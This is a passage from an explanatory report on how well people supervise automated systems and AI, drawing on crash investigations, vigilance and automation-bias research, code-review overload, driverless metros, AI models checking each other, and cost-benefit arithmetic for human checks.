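The outage still caused serious harm. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and firefighters heading to two fires found cars in their way. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that one spent 53 minutes on hold. So the outage overloaded the people who answer emergency workers as well as those who assist the cars. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to let emergency workers reach a person within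 30 seconds.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fits the staffing example, since the cars could handle most dark signals but shared a limited number of agents. Still, the cars' software generated the confirmation requests, and Waymo's main remedy was to change when the software sends them.

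Waymo can now mark an area as having a blackout. A Waymo manager said that cars in such an area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An automatic alert also warns staff when requests about these lights suddenly increase.

These changes should prevent the same backlog, but they remove a human check from some crossings. That is probably acceptable, given how many dark signals the cars had already crossed. But an earthquake could also block streets and bring down power lines, and cars might still need human help with those. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it could handle a surge in requests for help after an earthquake.

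### What the law and standards require

Markey's office found no US federal standards for remote assistance. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) sets a broader rule on human oversight for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. It does not apply directly to cars, which have separate EU rules.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The developer has to help them stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much. For systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm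 a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where it operates. Article 14 does not generally require continuous watching, and it sets no response time or ratio of supervisors to machines. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

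Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules.

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, gives factories more specific guidance. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including fences, tools and sensors. The standard concentrates on how people stop the robot and who can start it again. It does not require anyone to watch a robot that works automatically behind a fence.

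Besides an emergency stop, the robot needs a protective stop, which a safety device such as a light beam can trigger. If someone could still be inside the fence after a protective stop, a person has to make sure the area is empty and then deliberately reset the safeguard from outside. This rule was missing in the earlier example, where a robot restarted beside a kneeling technician.

Sometimes a technician has to move the robot from inside the fence, for example to teach it a new position. In the usual manual mode, the robot may travel no faster than 250 millimetres per second, and it moves only while the technician holds a switch in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either. While the technician has control, nobody may start the robot from another panel or over a network.

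The 2025 edition also added guidance, previously published separately, for robots that share a space with people and have no fence around them. The installer must assess each application as a whole, because a robot arm that can touch someone safely becomes dangerous when it holds a knife.

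## How well do people supervise automation?

Article 14 depends on a supervisor's ability to notice a malfunction and step in. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes this harder.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including abnormal situations nobody knew how to program for. Taking over in these situations requires more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong, but an operator who has watched screens for months has had no practice controlling the system.

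Bainbridge described three things operators lose when they supervise an automated plant instead of running it by hand. Their manual skill fades, so an operator who was once good at adjusting a chemical plant overshoots, and then can't tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment was wrong. Their knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades if they don't use it. Finally, they lack a feel for what the plant is doing when they have to take over. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time to prepare.

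In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because operators rarely have to intervene. She also saw a contradiction when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions.

Her paper was a short argument that drew on other people's studies, so its claims about attention, trust and skill need separate tests.

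### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She cited the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s because radar operators were missing submarines.

In Mackworth's best-known test, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened twelve times each half-hour. They missed about 16% of these double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three. Bainbridge's wording was too strong for this task, because although attention faded early, the volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the double jumps in the last half-hour.

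A double jump every two and a half minutes is also far more frequent than most machine failures, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for a tool among other objects, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) mixed a set of mammograms into a clinic's normal work, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. They missed 12% when they read the same set in a session where half of the cases were cancers.

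Making a machine more reliable can make the person supervising it worse at noticing the failures that remain. The machine may still be safer overall, but its designers can't assume that the supervisor will catch the same share of failures as before.

Shorter watches help people stay attentive. When Mackworth's volunteers alternated half-hours of watching and rest, their performance did not decline. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of frequent targets with immediate feedback. Many airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Bainbridge warned against making the machine itself fail more often to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted test cases avoid this problem if operators learn immediately which cases were planted.

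Her own remedy was an automatic alarm, because people get bored keeping watch. But she pointed out that someone then has to notice when the alarm stops working.

### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence justifies. It leads people to miss problems that the machine doesn't flag, and to follow wrong advice even when they can see evidence against it.

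Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both kinds of mistake in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Eighty students did a simulated flying task that included watching gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the students knew the gauges were always accurate.

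These figures cover only the moments when the aid was wrong, so they do not show that it did more harm than good. The students also weren't flying real aircraft, but professionals make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The study had no group without suggestions, so some of the errors may have been due to difficult images.

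Experience reduced the bias but did not remove it. Accountability may also help. In a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people made fewer of these errors when they knew they would have to justify their accuracy.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the timeline.

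| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and discarded her earlier positions at each switch |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 1 | The operator looked up |
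| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the steering wheel |

The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond, which was probably enough to avoid hitting her or at least to slow down. The operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving.

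The operator broke the rules by watching television at work, so the crash is not a clear example of attention fading by itself. But Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy in the eleven months to February 2018. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and the NTSB considered her distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation.

Uber's design depended heavily on the operator. The software delayed hard braking for a second because Uber feared false alarms, and it did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time the alert sounded, the car was less than four metres from the pedestrian. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and slowed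 the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one.

When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two hours. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system now sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

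Attention monitoring keeps people's eyes on the road, but that isn't always enough to prevent a crash. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people ride in a very reliable automated car on a test track, with reminders to watch the road. The car then failed to avoid an object in its path. Twenty-one people (28%) hit the object, even though they were looking at it and many had their hands on the wheel. They apparently expected the car to avoid it. Emergency braking doesn't depend on what the driver expects, so restoring it was probably the more valuable change.

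### Losing the skill

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can highlight possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied only examinations done without AI, by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards.

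The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But this was an observational study that compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed. The link with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured, but they could not adjust for those they hadn't.

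Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the computer to highlight a growth rather than lost any skill. That habit could disappear within weeks of working without AI. A study of three months before and three months after can't show whether the cause was habit or lost skill. The review found no other direct evidence on how clinicians perform without AI after getting used to it, and treats the result as an early signal.

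Research on pilots suggests that some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation reduced or off. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Bainbridge expected both manual and mental skills to fade, and in these pilots the mental ones had faded more.

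### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had switched itself off. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructed the pilots' last minutes from the flight recorders.

The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were flying through cloud at night. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, one of them said, "we've lost the speeds". He was right, and there was a procedure for this, which was to set a suitable nose angle and engine power. Neither pilot called for it. The pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. In less than a minute it was outside the limits in which it could fly.

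The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The recording ended 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, although the original fault had lasted at most about a minute.

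The aircraft's design made the pilots' task harder:

- The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but no message told the pilots this. The screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic engine control.
- Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the long stall warning.
- The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the software then rejected the sensor readings it needed. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, could therefore start the warning again, and raising the nose could silence it. At least twice, the pilot reacted to the returning warning by raising the nose.

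Neither co-pilot had trained to fly manually at high altitude. They had practised approaching a stall in a simulator at low altitude, where they expected the stall warning. The BEA also reviewed earlier cases in which crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and found that the crews tended not to use the emergency procedure. It therefore did not treat the accident as the failure of two unusually bad pilots.

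The accident closely fits Bainbridge's argument. The automation handed control to the pilots at the hardest moment, when they had not practised for the situation and had only seconds to understand what was wrong. The risk of death in flying fell greatly over the decades in which airliners became more automated, so the accident does not show that automation has made flying more dangerous.

Practice can help if it includes surprises. Landman and colleagues (2018) gave one group of pilots simulator training with varied, unpredictable problems, and another group the same kind of training with predictable ones. The first group did better when tested with an unexpected failure. The study was small, and a simulator can't reproduce real fear.

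Clearer alerts are the other obvious remedy. Bainbridge held that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and a message naming the airspeed fault would have made this failure obvious. But alerts also have to be reliable. Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined the results of 20 studies of imperfect warning and diagnostic aids, and estimated that people do worse with an aid that is less than about 70% reliable than with no aid.

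### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed more than 300 results from over 100 experiments and found that a person and an AI system together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them improved results when the person was the better of the two, but worsened them when the AI was. Many companies have a person check an AI system's decisions because they assume the pair will do better than either alone.

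*AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the analysis with newer studies, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results with very little human involvement. It estimates the shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the shortfall may not have grown. The agents may also have made errors when extracting the results.

A reviewer who catches most of an AI system's mistakes can still make the results worse. Suppose the system gets 90 of 100 cases right. A reviewer corrects eight of the ten mistakes, but also changes 12 right answers to wrong ones. The final score is 90 + 8 − 12 = 86, so the company would have done better without the review. A company therefore needs to know how many errors a reviewer introduces as well as how many they catch.

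Bainbridge reported an early case of the same problem from a 1980 study. A system performed worse with a computer aid because the operator still made the decisions, and checking the computer added work.

A person and an AI working together can do worse than the better of the two alone and still beat the person alone. Averages like these are also a poor guide to rare disasters. A supervisor who slightly lowers everyday accuracy may be worth having if they prevent one irreversible mistake. But a company should measure the person, the AI and the pair separately before assuming that a human check helps.

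### More work than anyone can review

A reviewer who does well with ten cases a day may do badly with a hundred. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 80% of errors, but only 40% when overloaded. Out of 100 errors, the overloaded reviewer misses 60 instead of 20, three times as many. If the overload came from a doubling of output at the same error rate, there are 200 errors and the reviewer misses 120, six times as many as before.

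Software teams face this problem now. A colleague usually reads a developer's proposed change (a pull request) before it goes into the product. AI has made writing code much faster, but reading it has not sped up as much. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that set a target to double output with AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the effects of such a target at a mid-sized company, where the review load rose as much as output and AI review largely replaced human review.

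The same paper draws on a survey and interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code. They described fatigue and reviews that were shallow or skipped. Developers thought AI reviewers improved quality and speed, but those who used them did not report less difficulty keeping up. These are developers' own accounts, so they do not show how many more faults got through. One company, StrongDM, tells its AI agents that humans must not review the code.

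*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public records of open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. For pull requests with signs of AI use, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when each contributor was given equal weight, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the share reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%. The records show whether a review took place, but not whether the reviewer read the code carefully.

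People also stop approving an agent's actions one by one as they get used to it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have been supervising by watching and stepping in instead, but the data do not show how many harmful actions they caught.

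The simplest remedy is to limit how much each person reviews. SmartBear, which sells review software, analysed 2,500 code reviews at Cisco in 2006. When reviewers read more than about 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. This may be partly because people read simple code faster, and simple code has fewer defects.

Limiting how much a reviewer reads leaves some work unread, so it matters which work the reviewer skips. Suppose AI produces 1,000 changes a month and 50 contain errors. The reviewer has time to read 500 changes properly or all 1,000 in a hurry.

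| Policy | Errors caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| Read all 1,000 in a hurry (40% caught) | 20 | 30 |
| Read a random 500 carefully (80% caught) | 20 | 30 |
| Read carefully the 500 riskiest, which contain 40 of the errors | 32 | 18 |

Reading a random half of the changes is no better than rushing through all of them. Selective escalation (sending only the riskier cases to a person) helps only if it picks out the cases most likely to be wrong, as was true of the vision model that referred oily castings.

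The strongest evidence that this can work comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, which Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either that procedure or one in which an AI system scored the risk first. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group but found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, with a similar rate of false alarms. The AI also marked suspicious areas, so the gain may not come entirely from better use of the radiologists' time. At least one radiologist still read every image, which is more human review than many AI-written programs now get.

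## Will more capable machines still need people?

In the MASAI breast-screening trial, at least one radiologist still read every image. Whether a better system could work without that radiologist depends on the radiologist's role. People work with machines for four main reasons: to repair them, to handle situations the machines can't, to look for errors nobody knows about yet, and to decide what a machine may do and take responsibility for the result.

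More capable machines need less human repair, but they still need some. A better controller can move an arm more gently and report a worn gearbox sooner, but the gears still wear. Robots may eventually install replacement gearboxes too, but owners will need technicians until someone shows robots doing this across a working fleet.

Unfamiliar situations also cause fewer problems, as long as the machine's job stays the same. A warehouse robot that learns to push a roll of plastic wrap aside no longer needs help with it. If its owner then sends it to the car park, it will encounter snow, dogs and delivery vans, and it may need help as often as before.

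Better machines make fewer errors, so people find fewer per hour of checking. But an owner can safely stop checking only after learning, from tests or from the checks themselves, how rare the errors have become.

More capable machines will still need people with authority over them. An AI system might choose a better speed limit for warehouse robots than the manager does, but someone still has to decide to use that limit. Courts also can't make software pay damages, which is why Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake. Legislators could change who is legally responsible for a machine, but better engineering would not.

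### Lifts and driverless metros

Some machines already work without a supervisor present. Lifts once had operators, who closed the doors and stopped the car level with the floor, until automatic controls took over both tasks. The economist James Bessen found in 2016 that, of about 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, lift operator was the only one that automation had eliminated. Technicians still inspect the cables and brakes, and someone answers the emergency phone, but nobody supervises each trip.

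Metro Magazine reports that a Copenhagen Metro official reassured passengers with the same comparison, telling them that a driverless train is just like a lift without an operator. RATP Group's *Helping you navigate the city easily with automated metros* explains that on an unattended metro line, the system runs the trains with no staff on board, and people monitor them from a control centre. Trackopedia's *Latest news on railway lines* cites an industry study that counted 1,686 kilometres of unattended lines in 2023. Unattended metros made up only 9% of the world's metro length. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by a metro operator, puts the total above 2,300 kilometres.

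Paris converted Line 4 to unattended operation while it stayed open, running trains both with and without drivers for more than a year. RATP Dev reports that peak-hour service rose from 91% to 102%, presumably of the planned number of trains. The company sells this kind of work, so it has an incentive to highlight successes. The line also got platform-edge doors, and trespassing fell to zero in 2024.

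Those doors help explain why metros can run without drivers. A train in a closed tunnel, like a lift in its shaft, rarely meets anything unexpected. Engineers simplified the surroundings so that the train wouldn't have to cope with conditions like those on a street. The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless freight trains on its own railway in Western Australia, and staff monitor them from Perth, nearly 1,000 miles away. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Freight Rail Automation*, these trains generally need a person in the cab only when they enter or leave a port, presumably because ports are busier and less predictable.

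### Who still works on a driverless metro?

The Copenhagen Metro has run without drivers since it opened in 2002. It carries 370,000 passengers a day, and its operator has more than 700 employees, according to Metro Service's *About us*. Those employees include staff for the city's light rail, for which Metro Service's *Together on the journey* says the company planned to hire up to 180 people. The metro alone therefore probably employs more than 500.

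Traffic controllers, passenger information operators and supervisors staff the control room 24 hours a day. Technicians maintain the trains in two workshops, and stewards help passengers and can drive a train by hand if necessary. Metro Service reports that over 99% of the year's 12 million departures are on time, which still allows for more than 300 late departures a day.

Intelligent Transport's *Copenhagen Metro* gives older figures of about 90 stewards, a similar number of technical staff and about 30 control-room staff, with at least five of them on duty at peak times. Only about one in seven of these employees worked in the control room. A small team can cover a busy line. ITS International reports that three supervisors manage the control centre of Paris Line 1, which carries 750,000 passengers a day.

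*Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency*, a 2015 study of 23 lines, concluded that unattended operation could cut staff numbers by 30% to 70%, so even the largest cut would leave 30% of the staff. The study, which relied on questionnaires and interviews with metro operators, also found that lines built for unattended trains cost more. Community of Metros' *Research* found that some operators keep an attendant on every train, for example to help passengers, although the trains can run without one.

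Driverless metros no longer have a person watching each train, but they still need people to make repairs, help when something unusual happens and make decisions about the service.

### When people add errors

Removing a supervisor also removes the supervisor's mistakes. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash and nobody was hurt, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

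The car was in a safe state until the human answer took it out of that state, but this doesn't show that the software would have done better alone. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software while regulators investigated its cars for passing stopped school buses. Five ordinary drivers also passed the same bus.

In another case, a Waymo car braked but hit a child, who suffered minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a remote agent called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Software could make that call automatically, but a person can also answer the dispatcher's questions and respond to whatever happens next.

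### Is the need for supervision permanent?

Erik Nieves, co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Plus One Robotics, argued in 2026 that the need for trust is permanent. His company sells robots that people supervise remotely, so it benefits if customers agree. He is probably right, but trust doesn't always require a supervisor. Passengers trust a lift with no operator because of inspections, a long safety record and brakes that grip if a cable breaks.

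More capable machines will probably still need supervision, because owners tend to give them harder jobs. Some machines, such as metro trains, do the same job for decades. But robot makers are moving their machines from fenced factory cells into shops, and companies that once used AI to answer questions now let it change databases. In these new jobs, machines face unfamiliar situations and have more opportunity to do damage.

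*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers took on more complex tasks this year and generally succeeded more often. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one intervention.

OpenAI measured this itself, using an AI system to classify the records and leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It doesn't define an intervention precisely and refers only to the need for "significant human steering", so the count may include cases where researchers changed their minds about what they wanted as well as cases where they rescued a stuck agent. The count also covers only tasks that succeeded, so it doesn't show how often people stepped in and the task still failed. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI also used its own metrics when it announced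 that it had built an "automated research intern".

The figure is still informative because a company announcing progress in automation had little reason to exaggerate how much help its agents need. OpenAI adds that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human work, so its researchers couldn't watch every agent all the time.

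### Can machines check machines?

A second AI system can check the first, but this helps only if the second rejects answers that the first got wrong.

Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of its right answers. The agent keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. If the checker also accepts 20% of the wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right is

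(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) ≈ 92%

If the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent and accepts 80% of the agent's wrong answers, that share is only 73%, barely higher than with no check.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured the gain from checking answers in experiments with 37 openly available models. Models gained most when a model from a different family checked their answers, and least when they checked their own. The more similar two models' answers were, the more often the checker accepted wrong ones.

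Lu and colleagues also found larger gains from checking in logic and mathematics than in factual recall. A sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, because the checker only has to look for repeated digits. Checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as answering the question, so a model that lacks that knowledge can't supply it by checking.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested how well AI models find errors in ordinary work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were then planted in each. A new session of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors. A second review by that model found only eight more, while a review by GPT-5.4, from another company, found 29 more.

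Together the two models found 85 errors and missed 65. If they had missed errors independently, they would have missed about 54, so they tended to miss the same errors. Part of the benefit may also have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since it found 64 errors by itself. Among the 145 errors where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

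This was a small experiment by a single author. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand. Claude's results varied widely, from 29 to 56 errors per round of reviews. Most of the findings matched no planted error, so a person using these reviews would have had to sort real problems from false alarms.

Two different models can also miss the same errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gave two older models manuscripts with 145 known errors. They found 12.1% of the errors on average, and 22.2% when told to verify the content. With the ordinary instructions, neither model found any of the errors that reversed a trend, so using both gave no protection against that kind. Newer systems find more errors but still miss many. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one system found 40.7% of the errors planted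 in astrophysics papers, but only 8.9% of the citation errors. The best system's overall detection rate was about 30 percentage points higher.

A single checker can also repeat its own mistake. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined how an automatic checker judged groups of eight answers to the same question. The checker's errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight judgements were equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for simple formatting but much higher for answers such as fractions and square roots. If a checker can't read a certain way of writing fractions, it will probably reject the same correct answer every time.

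A different kind of evidence is often better than another opinion. A camera can check a worn encoder, and running a program can expose a mistake that two models missed when they read the code.

### When is supervision worth its cost?

Multiplying the probability of a failure, P, by the loss it causes, L, gives the average loss per task. If a supervisor prevents a share c of the failures, supervision saves money on average when

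P × L × c > cost of supervising one task

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices and gets one in 1,000 wrong. A person can check each payment for $2 and catch 80% of the mistakes. The table shows the average cost per payment, including the cost of checking, for this agent and a better one that gets one in 10,000 wrong.

| Loss per mistake | First agent, no check | First agent, checked | Better agent, no check | Better agent, checked |
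|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.10 | $2.02 | $0.01 | $2.00 |
| $10,000 | $10 | $4 | $1 | $2.20 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $202 | $100 | $22 |

Checking the first agent is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than $2,500. For the better agent, the threshold is $25,000. But if the company responds by having the better agent handle payments ten times as large, the average loss and the value of checking are the same as before.

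The calculation changes if the person checking payments also makes mistakes. Suppose they wrongly alter one correct payment in 5,000, and each of these mistakes costs as much as one of the agent's. In 10,000 payments, checking the first agent prevents eight mistakes and adds two. Checking the better agent prevents 0.8 and adds two, so it does more harm than good however much each mistake costs. The company could reduce that harm by letting the person pause a payment but not change it.

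All this assumes the company knows how often the agent fails. By the rule of three, it would need about 30,000 payments without a mistake to support a claim that the agent fails at most once in 10,000. Until it has that evidence, it can't tell whether the check is still needed.

Averages can also mislead when losses are very unequal. Ten thousand losses of $100 total the same as one loss of $1 million, but the single loss might bankrupt the company. When Rabanser and colleagues scored the harm done by AI agents, they gave a high-severity violation four times the weight of a low-severity one (1 versus 0.25). Those weights work for comparing agents on a benchmark, but the largest loss in the table is 10,000 times the smallest, so a company should use its own estimates of loss.

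The company could let the better agent make payments of up to $25,000 alone and have a person check larger ones. If one payment in 100 is over $25,000, checking costs an average of two cents per payment instead of two dollars.
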